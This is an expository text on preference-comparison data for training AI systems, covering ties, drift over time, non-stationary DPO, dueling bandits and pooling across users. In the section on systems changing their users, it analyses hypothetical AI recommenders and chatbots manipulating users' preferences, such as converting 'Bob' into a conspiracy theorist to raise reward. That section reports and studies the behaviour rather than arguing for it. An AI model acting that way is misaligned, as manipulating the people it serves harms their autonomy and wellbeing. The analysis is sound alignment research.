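### What a forced choice hides

Whether users can decline to choose depends on the interface. Arena accepts ties, but Lambert points out that the eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work forces every annotator to lean one way. In the memory study, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 comparisons, or 18%. A forced choice would have turned all of these into wins or losses.

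Suppose 100 users compare A with B, and 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 have no preference. Another 100 compare A with C, and 60 prefer A, 20 prefer C and 20 have no preference. The entries depend on what happens to the undecided users:

| Treatment of undecided users | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Count half a win for each side | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Force a choice, and they pick at random | 0.65 | 0.70 |
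| Force a choice, and they pick the longer response (B or C) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B looks like the weaker opponent if we leave out the undecided users, but C does if we count each undecided user as half a win for each response. If undecided users pick the longer response, B beats A, even though four times as many people prefer A to B as prefer B to A.

An analyst can avoid this choice by recording ties as a third outcome. The complement rule then no longer holds for wins alone, since 0.4 + 0.1 is only 0.5, and each pair needs two numbers instead of one. For ten options that makes 90 numbers instead of 45. A simple extension of Bradley–Terry assumes that users declare a tie unless the difference they feel exceeds a threshold t:

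P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(i) − u(j) − t))).

The formula for j is the same with i and j swapped, and the rest of the probability goes to ties. If the threshold t can differ between pairs, the counts for A and B give a score difference of 0.896 and a threshold of 1.30. The counts for A and C give the same score difference and a threshold of 0.49. In this model B and C are equally good, but users are more willing to call A and B a tie than A and C.

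"Equally good" and "no opinion" are different answers. When someone judges two responses to be equal, it is reasonable to record half a win for each. Someone who cannot judge has given no information about the responses, so it makes more sense to leave that answer out and report how many people gave it. If an interface has a single button for both answers, it is impossible to treat each correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, and suggest that frequent use of it may reveal ambiguous items or unclear criteria.

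In real data, how we treat ties sometimes matters little. When Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the responses in the memory study, participants preferred the one without personal information 59.5% of the time, preferred the one with it 30.7% of the time, and rated the two about the same 9.8% of the time. The matrix entry for the response without personal information is 0.66 if we leave out ties and 0.64 if we count each tie as half a win. Removing weak preferences discards much more data. The researchers built and tested their reward model on only the 291 of 821 judgments in which participants had called one response much better, because slight preferences were less consistent.

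A forced choice also hides whether the losing response was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each response separately. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three responses, and for 85 prompts a majority accepted at least two of the responses. *Hidden Consensus* argues that single-winner methods discard answers that are valid from different cultural or historical viewpoints. It gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

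If participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%, about 86 prompts would have passed the same test, so the count of 85 does not show that such viewpoints explain the results. The count still shows how much a comparison can leave out. For example, three people could all prefer 1957 to 1963, giving an entry of 1, and also accept both answers.

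## When preferences change over time

All the estimates so far assume that the probabilities stay constant while answers are collected. To drop that assumption, let P_t be the preference matrix at time t. An ordinary preference matrix is then an average of these matrices, weighted by the number of answers at each time. Drift is a change in P_t, whereas a user can give inconsistent answers even when the probabilities stay the same.

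Suppose P_t(A,B) falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over a year. At least four things could have happened:

- Users changed their minds, perhaps because they learned something new about A.
- The mix of users changed. Seven in ten of the early users preferred A and only three in ten of the later ones did, but no individual switched.
- The options changed. On a leaderboard, a developer may update the language model behind the name A, so that one row describes two different models.
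- The standard of judgement changed. New instructions may tell annotators to put safety before helpfulness, and the same people then choose differently.

Only the first of these causes is a change in people's preferences, and the others each need a different remedy. If the mix of users changed, an analyst who knows who gave each answer can reweight the answers to keep the mix constant. An updated model should get its own row, and answers given under new instructions belong in a separate matrix.

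Combining answers from different dates can also create patterns that appear in no single date's matrix. Suppose every user ranks the options A, B, C in spring, B, C, A in summer and C, A, B in autumn. If the analyst collects all the answers about A and B in spring, about B and C in summer, and about C and A in autumn, the table will show a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The cycle is this strong partly because of the collection schedule. Comparing every pair equally often in all three seasons would still produce a cycle, but with probabilities of only two thirds, as with the professor whose nearest meeting place changed from day to day.

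### How much of the past to use

If P_t(A,B) falls evenly from 0.7 to 0.3 over the course of 1,000 answers about A and B, using all of them gives an estimate of about 0.5 with a margin of error of 0.03, although the current probability is 0.3. Collecting more answers over the same period would narrow the margin, but the estimate would still be about 0.5.

The simplest remedy is to use only the last w answers. The probability falls by 0.0004 per answer, so the average over this window is too high by half of 0.0004w, or 0.0002w. This lag grows with the window, while the sampling error shrinks. With p near 0.3, the average squared error is roughly

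(0.0002w)² + 0.21/w,

which is smallest when w³ = 0.21/0.00000008. That gives a window of about 138 answers:

| Answers used | Lag | Sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 138 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 300 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.015 | 0.201 |

Even the best window leaves a typical error near 0.05. If ten times as many answers arrived during the same decline, the best window would hold about 640 of them and the error would fall to 0.022, a factor of about 2.2. If the probability were fixed, ten times as many answers would reduce the error by a factor of 3.2.

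An analyst who knew the decline was a straight line could fit one to all 1,000 answers and estimate the final probability with an error of about 0.03. But if the decline had stopped halfway, the fitted line would keep falling and miss the true value. In practice, analysts don't know the shape or speed of the drift, so they have to try several windows and see which best predicts the answers that come next.

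### Scores that move

A dynamic Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score that depends on time:

P_t(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_t(i) − u_t(j)))).

In the example above, the difference between A's score and B's falls from 0.847 to −0.847. Fitting separate scores for every date would leave very few answers per score, so the analyst has to assume some connection between dates. The analyst can assume that scores change smoothly, so that answers from nearby dates help to estimate each date's scores. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (2024) instead models each option's score as a fixed term plus a linear function of measured quantities that can differ between comparisons. This lets a player's score rise and fall over a career without a separate score for every match.

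As in the static model, only relative scores are meaningful. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) scales the strengths to sum to one at every moment, so a fall in an item's curve does not show that users like it less. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, A's share is 0.57. If C's strength then rises to 4, A's share falls to 0.40, although users still choose A over B as often as before.

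The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, updates scores after each result. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) calls Elo a representative time-dependent extension of Bradley–Terry. The winner's score rises by a fixed step size times the probability the model had assigned to the opposite result, and the loser's score falls by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1 and a favourite given a 0.8 probability of winning, each score moves by 0.02 if the favourite wins and by 0.08 if the favourite loses. Later updates gradually outweigh old results.

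Exponential discounting weights an answer from k answers ago by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. For the decline from 0.7 to 0.3, the best γ is about 0.9855, which halves an answer's weight about every 47 answers. The typical error is again about 0.05, so discounting has no advantage over a window when the drift is this steady.

### Training a language model on dated comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Their version, non-stationary DPO, needs the date of each comparison. If T is the current time step and a user gave an answer at step t, the loss is

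Σ γ^(T−t−1) × (DPO's usual penalty for that answer).

With γ = 0.95, answers from the latest step have a weight of 1, those from ten steps earlier 0.60, and those from fifty steps earlier 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, as measured by the current reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of the order of

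d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters and B is a limit on how far the true parameters move over the whole period. The proof covers a simplified class of models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the text, up to a normalising constant. It also requires data from every time step, and γ has to be set using B, which the proof treats as known.

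For a fixed amount of drift, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences don't change. If preferences keep drifting at the same speed, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows instead of shrinking. The guarantee is therefore useful when preferences change by a limited amount over a large data set, but not when they drift indefinitely.

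All the experiments used simulated drift. In one, Son and colleagues took survey questions about global issues and gradually moved the answer probabilities from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. They kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries. The language model Llama-2-7B, trained with the discounted loss, predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help much. This experiment resembles a changing mix of users more than people changing their minds, because a survey would find the same blend of probabilities if one country's respondents gradually replaced the other's.

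Another experiment spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and switched the source of the labels from one reward model to another partway through. The discounted loss gives the newer labels much more than their share of the data:

| Step at which labels switch | Share of data with new labels | Share of weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

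When the two reward models disagree on every training pair and the switch comes at step 81, ordinary DPO has four outdated labels for each current one, so it learns the old preferences. Non-stationary DPO kept its accuracy above 50% in these tests. Its lead over the methods that ignore time reached 20 percentage points across this experiment and a similar one, in which the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the reward models disagreed on 70% of the pairs or fewer, non-stationary DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO.

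The two methods also performed equally well when there was no switch. Son and colleagues conclude that discounting does no harm when there is no drift, but that will not hold for every data set. At γ = 0.95, the 100 weighted steps contain about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps. This loss made no visible difference with 10,000 comparisons, but it could matter with 500.

In the helpfulness and safety experiment, the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. Their tests on artificial data suggest that γ doesn't need to be exact, since accuracy stayed above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97. By contrast, a window worked best when it was about as long as the last stable period and got worse when it reached further back.

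To avoid retraining, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers the current reward from a few recent comparisons in its input. Wins and losses show only the direction of each preference, so the method also uses response times, which carry information about how strong the preference is. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) considers the danger that frequent updates may erase desirable behaviour from earlier training. It describes a loss with two penalties, one based on current preferences and one for moving away from earlier versions of the model. A larger second penalty protects the old behaviour but slows the model's response to drift.

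*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an assistant must keep checking its choices with the user. Suppose the right action changes once, at a random moment, and nothing else changes. An assistant that ignores feedback on its actions cannot know when the change happened, so it will be wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average. One that updates after its first error following each change makes mistakes in proportion to the number of changes. But this result assumes that a single correction reveals the right action. In a preference matrix, one loss for option A doesn't indicate a change if A has always lost three in ten comparisons.

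### Choosing pairs while the matrix changes

The methods so far learn from answers already in a data set, but a search engine or recommender system also decides which pairs to show next. Researchers call this problem dueling bandits, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. In each round, a learner picks two options, a user chooses between them, and the learner uses the result to pick the next pair. In the non-stationary version, the preference matrix P_t may change between rounds.

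The learner's regret measures what its picks cost. If it shows options i and j while b is the current best option, the regret for that round is

[P_t(b,i) + P_t(b,j) − 1] / 2.

In the 4-2-1 example, showing B and C gives a regret of (0.667 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.233. The learner may also pick A for both places, which gives zero regret but no new information.

Static regret compares the learner with the best single option over the whole period. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, show why this measure is too lenient. Suppose A always beats B for the first 500 rounds and always loses to B for the next 500. A learner that picks A throughout has almost no static regret, because no single option would have done better. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round, so its regret is 0.5 in each of the last 500 rounds, or 250 in total.

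No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the matrix may change completely in every round, so the bounds depend on how much it changes. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, use two measures. S is the number of switches, and V is the total change, which adds up the largest change in any entry from each round to the next. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds with ten options give:

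| What the learner knows in advance | Bound on total regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| That there are 10 switches | √(SKT) | 0.010 |
| Nothing about the 10 switches | S√(KT) | 0.032 |
| That the total change is 0.4 | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 0.016 |

Here K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. Saha and Gupta prove that no method can do substantially better than the bounds in the first and third rows. The cube roots in the third row also appear in the window example, where the best window's error was proportional to the cube root of the change per answer, V/T. Summing an error of that size over T rounds gives V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

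Counting every change in the preference matrix overstates the difficulty. Suppose A always beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B and C take turns beating each other. A remains the best pick even though the matrix changes in every round. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore count only the rounds in which the Condorcet winner changes. If there are S such rounds, their method achieves a bound proportional to √(ST) without knowing S in advance.

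Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, ask whether a learner can also ignore changes of winner that hardly matter. They count a shift as significant only once every option has done badly over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift. An option does badly over a stretch of n rounds if it falls short of the current winners by a total of at least √(Kn), where K is the number of options. With three options and 300 rounds, that total is 30, or an average of 0.1 per round. If no significant shift occurs, at least one option remains a safe pick throughout.

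Suk and Agarwal prove that a learner can fail to find the safe option even when every round has a Condorcet winner. In their example, a coin toss before each round decides between two matrices. In one, A always beats C, while A beats B and B beats C only slightly more than half the time. The other reverses all three results. B is safe because the current winner beats it only slightly more than half the time. But averaged over the coin tosses, every comparison comes out even, so the learner sees the same data whichever option is safe. For any strategy, some arrangement of the options leads to a loss of at least T/8 over T rounds, or 125 over 1,000 rounds. This is consistent with the earlier bounds, which allow large losses when the matrix and its winner change as often as they do here, in about half the rounds.

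Tracking becomes possible if every P_t satisfies both strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. The second condition requires that when A ranks above B and B above C, A's margin over C is at most the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, where a margin is the distance of the probability from one half. (This differs from the triangle inequality for mixtures of rankings.) Every Bradley–Terry table satisfies both conditions. In the 4-2-1 example, A's margin of 0.3 over C is less than 0.167 + 0.167. The table with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 violates the inequality because 0.4 is more than 0.1 + 0.1. Under both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's method achieves regret of about √(K(L+1)T), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. They prove that neither condition is sufficient alone.

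The impossible case resembles a website whose visitors come at random from two groups with opposite preferences. Learning is difficult there because the learner doesn't know which group each visitor belongs to. The case is an unlikely model of taste that drifts over months.

### How much people change in two weeks

Few studies have measured drift in the same people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as number of dependants, years of life gained and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these were the same in every session and appeared twice per session, with the features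 and patients in random order.

On average, participants departed from their own most common answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were more consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other than when the features were evenly divided. Someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would depart from their own majority answer only 34% of the time, because the majority is identified after the tosses, so 20% is more inconsistent than it looks.

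These figures include people who contradicted themselves within a session, so they don't measure drift. To look for drift, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the same person's models from two sessions agreed on new comparisons, after allowing for chance. Sixty answers are few for fitting a model with eight features, so some disagreement would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. But agreement also fell as the time between sessions grew, which sampling error alone would not explain. The relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

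Keswani and colleagues found that the change was concentrated in 153 participants who were below the median in both how steady their answers were and how well their models agreed with each other. For this group, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. The trend was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session and just missed significance for the second. It was smaller in the other participants.

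Models trained on each person's own answers also had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 steadiest people. An inconsistent person is hard to predict even if their probabilities never change, so that gap is not evidence of drift.

This study also can't separate the effects of time from those of practice, because participants had already made 240 of these comparisons by the fifth session. The steadier participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have worked out what they think matters most, or may have become tired and simplified their decisions to save effort. The data do not show which, and two weeks is too short to reveal how moral views change over years. The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary patients, so doctors who make real allocations might be steadier.

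### When the system changes its users

People's preferences may also change because of the system that learns from them. A recommender that shows mostly short videos may leave its users less willing to watch long ones, and their later choices will then seem to confirm that they wanted short videos. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws the same lesson from research on media use, where people's interests and choices influence each other. Repeated choices are therefore not always evidence of a fixed preference. In a conversation with an AI assistant, the next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes this loop for language models, which learn from people's preferences while their output influences those preferences.

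Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the incentives this creates. In their model, the person has a cognitive state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good under one and bad under another. The designer has to choose which state's reward function to use at each step.

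Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob doesn't want this now, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want more. If the system maximises reward as Bob judges it at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. The total is positive after three steps, so for any interaction longer than two steps the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to this objective, because they add up users' clicks regardless of what state the users are in when they click.

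Fixing the reward at Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracies forever. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the similar case of a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought but might have come to question them without the chatbot's encouragement.

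They then compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations. They also point out that the mathematics does not distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the system had persuaded Bob to take up a sport that he expected to hate and now loves. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would approve of the result.

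*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on influence instead of a single correct objective. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those expected under a baseline policy, and limits both the change in any one step and the total over time. For a preference matrix, suppose P_t(A,B) falls from 0.7 to 0.3 among people who use the system and from 0.7 to 0.6 among similar people who use the baseline. The system then accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 drop. Nobody can observe the same person under both policies, so this requires a comparison group, ideally one chosen at random. It also requires choosing a baseline, and the paper accepts that this choice depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

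### Which preferences should count

Discounting old answers gives a better estimate of current preferences, but whether those are the right target is a separate question. Son and colleagues prioritize current preferences, and they acknowledge that people who use the finished model later will get one trained on their past preferences.

Whether to discount older answers depends partly on why preferences changed. If the mix of users changed, discounting gives recent arrivals more influence than earlier users, who may still hold the same opinions. If participants in the kidney study simplified their decisions because they were tired, their earlier answers are the better guide, but if they did so because they had worked out what they think, their later answers are better. If the system itself changed the preferences, discounting gives the most weight to the answers the system has influenced most.

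Current practice often ignores why preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that alignment methods usually treat values as fixed, either by adopting one set as a permanent target or fitting an assistant to whatever it currently infers about its user. The paper reports Kanwal and Tran's 2026 argument that alignment should instead regulate how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences.

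Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell legitimate changes from arbitrary ones, and recommend asking people for their reasons. But reasons do not always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. With a discount of 0.95 per request, an instruction from 14 requests ago has about half the weight of a new one, so the assistant would soon place the order, even though Alice gave the instruction to guard against such requests. If the assistant asks her which of the two she really wants, she will be answering while she wants fast food.

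## What happens when many people's answers are pooled

Most preference matrices combine answers from many people. Even if each person answers carefully and never changes their mind, the combined matrix can contain patterns that match no individual's preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that matrix can also rank the options differently depending on who answered most and which pairs they saw.

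### Who sets the weights

If P_u(i,j) is the probability that user u chooses i over j, the pooled matrix is

P(i,j) = Σ w_u P_u(i,j),

where the sum runs over users and w_u is user u's share of the answers about i and j. Unless the analyst reweights the answers, people who answer more count for more. Suppose 90 users each compare A with B 10 times and choose A 80% of the time, while 10 users each compare them 210 times and choose A 30% of the time. The ten busiest users supply 2,100 of the 3,000 answers, so the pooled entry is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. If every user counted equally, it would be 0.75, and A would win easily.

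The weights can also differ between pairs. If programmers give most of the answers about A and B and poets give most of the answers about B and C, the two entries describe different groups of people.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the fitted model's input. Examples include the user's identity, the day of the week and the standard the user was asked to apply. The formula for the pooled matrix works for all of these if u stands for the context instead of the user.

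### Cycles from consistent groups

If three equal groups of people always rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the pooled matrix shows a two-thirds preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A. This is the same cycle that one professor produced by teaching in three different buildings, but here nobody's ranking changes.

The groups don't have to be equal to produce a cycle. Only the ABC group puts A above C, so the entry for C over A is 1 minus that group's share. Similarly, A over B is 1 minus the BCA group's share, and B over C is 1 minus the CAB group's share. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, these entries are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.75, so the cycle remains. It disappears only when one group has at least half of the weight. Because the weights depend on who answers most, a few very active users can create or remove a cycle without anyone changing their mind.

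### Mixtures that do not fit Bradley–Terry

Pooling can also break the Bradley–Terry model without creating a cycle. Suppose half of the users have strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with strengths 9, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Indifferent users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.7 |

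Each half follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In the pooled table, the odds of A over B are 0.625/0.375 = 1.67, and so are the odds of B over C. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C would then be 1.67 × 1.67 = 2.78, or a probability of 0.735. The table has 0.7, so no set of scores fits it. This happens because the model adds log-odds, whereas pooling averages probabilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent every mixture of Bradley–Terry users.

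The same table would result if every user had strengths of 9, 3 and 1 and mistakes flipped a quarter of the answers, so a table that fails to fit Bradley–Terry doesn't prove that users disagree. Users can also disagree when the table does fit. If half of them have strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and the other half have 1, 2 and 4, every pooled entry is 0.5. Equal scores fit this table perfectly, although no user is indifferent between any two options.

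Pukdee and colleagues give a condition under which comparison data fit Bradley–Terry, whether the data come from one person or many. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning responses are drawn from one distribution and the losing responses are drawn independently from another. The data then fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among the winners to its share among the losers. Conversely, any table that fits Bradley–Terry could have come from a data set of this kind.

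Mixed populations can meet this condition if the developer collects the data in the right way. Suppose each user from the example names a response they like, and the developer records it as the winner over a response drawn at random, skipping cases where the two are the same. The first half of the users name A, B and C with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and the indifferent half name each a third of the time. Among the pooled winners, A has a share of 51.3%, B 28.2% and C 20.5%, and each winner is paired equally often with the other two responses. The entries are now 0.645 for A over B, 0.579 for B over C and 0.714 for A over C. Their log-odds add up exactly, so one set of scores fits them, but those scores describe neither group. The entries differ from the earlier table because this collection method changes each group's weight from pair to pair.

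Pukdee and colleagues warn that data can badly violate the condition when the winning response is an edited version of the losing one, because the two are far from independent.

### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Developers usually fit Bradley–Terry to pooled data whether or not the model holds. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda scores if every pair appears equally often and there are enough answers to make sampling noise negligible.

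The proof starts from the condition that the fit must match each option's total wins. If u(i) is the fitted score of option i and σ is the logistic function, then for every option

Σ σ(u(i) − u(k)) = Σ P(i,k),

where both sums run over the other options k. The right side is the Borda score of i multiplied by the number of other options.

Suppose option i has a higher fitted score than option j. Then i has a higher fitted probability of beating any third option. The fitted probability that i beats j is also above one half, while the probability that j beats i is below one half. The left side is therefore larger for i, so the right side is too, which means i has the higher Borda score. If the fitted scores of i and j are equal, the same reasoning shows that their Borda scores are equal. The two orders therefore match.

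The argument requires no assumption about how users choose. It also holds with the usual penalty on large scores, because the penalty only adds to the left side a term that increases with u(i).

The Borda order can differ from what most users want. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three groups, whose members each assign a utility to every option. (A utility here is a user's own score for an option, as opposed to the score that an analyst fits to the pooled data.)

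| Share of users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Users always choose the option with the higher utility, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and has by far the highest average utility. But the Borda scores are 0.6 for A and 0.65 for B, because B beats C so often. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A about 54% of the time, although B wins only 40% of the time.

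### How the choice of pairs changes the order

That result assumes that users see each pair equally often. If they see A against B twice as often as either of the other pairs, A's total is 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8 wins and B's is 2 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.7. A and B still have the same number of comparisons, so the fit ranks A first. The order changes once users compare A with B more than 1.5 times as often as either other pair, even though no user's preferences have changed. Collecting more answers doesn't solve this, because a fit that cannot match every pair still gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often.

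Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to uneven sampling. If a developer draws both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution, the fit ranks responses by their probability of beating another response drawn from that distribution. The result also covers DPO. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, which were almost tied to begin with.

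To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated the utility of each answer for groups such as Republicans and Democrats, then calculated the Borda order under different sampling distributions. Departing from uniform sampling could change the order in 306 questions (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the questions whose order could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change it.

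One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With uniform sampling, the third answer had the highest Borda score, although each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility.

These figures depend on simulated comparisons, because the respondents picked one answer from a list and never compared two. Someone who picks "not at all likely" is also describing their plans and may have no preference between the answers. The study therefore shows that ordinary levels of disagreement can make the order sensitive to sampling, but the 20% is not an estimate for data on language models.

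Public leaderboards may have a similar problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. The two models in a pair are therefore not drawn independently from one distribution, and Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to such data.

### How pooling loses the strength of preferences

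The pooled matrix can favour one option even though the other has the higher average utility. Suppose 85% of users prefer B to A by 0.1 and 15% prefer A to B by 0.9, and that everyone follows Bradley–Terry with an inverse temperature of β = 5. A's average advantage is

0.15 × 0.9 − 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Users in the large group choose B with probability 0.622, and users in the small group choose A with probability 0.989. A therefore wins

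0.85 × 0.378 + 0.15 × 0.989 = 0.469

of the comparisons, so B looks like the better option.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The small group's preference is nine times as strong as the large group's, but it moves the probability only four times as far from one half (0.489 compared with 0.122). The large group has 5.7 times as many people. That is less than nine, so A has the higher average utility, but more than four, so B wins more comparisons.

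The result depends on how consistently users choose:

| β | Share of comparisons that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 0.469 |
| 20 | 0.251 |
| No randomness | 0.150 |

When users are very inconsistent, the curve is nearly straight over the range of their preferences, so the option with the higher average utility wins. As they become more consistent, the table approaches a headcount of how many users prefer each option. Collecting more careful answers can therefore make the pooled order worse if the aim is to maximise average utility.

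Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could affect an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few low-income customers need that information to learn how they can afford college. Pooled comparisons would train the assistant to mention the grant less often.

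Average utility is a debatable aim. Shirali and colleagues argue for it partly on mathematical grounds. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's utilities. Moving one user's zero point could change the result of a rule such as "pick the option whose least satisfied user is best off", but not the option a weighted average favours. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

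The unit of measurement is a harder problem for this argument, because comparisons cannot separate β from the size of a user's utility differences. The 85/15 example avoids this problem by giving everyone the same β. In real data, averaging fitted utilities would give more weight to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that following the users with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

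### What anonymous answers cannot reveal

Three groups of researchers have proved that no method, Bradley–Terry or any other, can in general recover the average utilities from the pooled data if the answers are anonymous.

The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses two options, A and B, and users who always choose the one they prefer. A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the users and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another population, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Half of the users choose B in both populations, so the matrix entry is 0.5 in both. Any method that uses only this entry must give the same answer for both populations about which option has the higher average, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

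These users are perfectly consistent, whereas under Bradley–Terry a user's inconsistency reveals how strongly they feel. But Gölz and colleagues prove that this inconsistency doesn't help when each user gives a single comparison, even if the analyst knows β.

Their construction works as follows for two options and β = 5. In the first population, 19.9% of users give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. The other 80.1% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 0.1. The first group chooses A with probability 0.993 and the second with probability 0.378, so the pooled entry is

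0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.5.

A's average utility is 0.199, and B's is 0.080. Swapping the names A and B gives a second population whose pooled entry is also 0.5, but in which B has the higher average. Since each user answers once, the data from either population look like a series of fair coin tosses, and no analysis can determine which population produced them. With more than two options, one option can take the role of A and all the others the role of B. Every entry is still 0.5, so the option in A's role can be identified only by guessing.

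Shirali and colleagues show that the problem isn't specific to the logistic curve. In any population where A's average utility is higher than B's by 1, we can multiply everyone's utilities by 100 and then add indifferent users until the original users are 1% of the total. The average difference is still 1, but 99% of users choose at random, so the pooled entry is between 0.495 and 0.505. With a factor of 1,000, it is between 0.4995 and 0.5005, and distinguishing either end of that range from 0.5 would take almost four million answers. The factor can be as large as we like, so no fixed number of answers is enough to distinguish the entry from 0.5 in every population with the same average difference.

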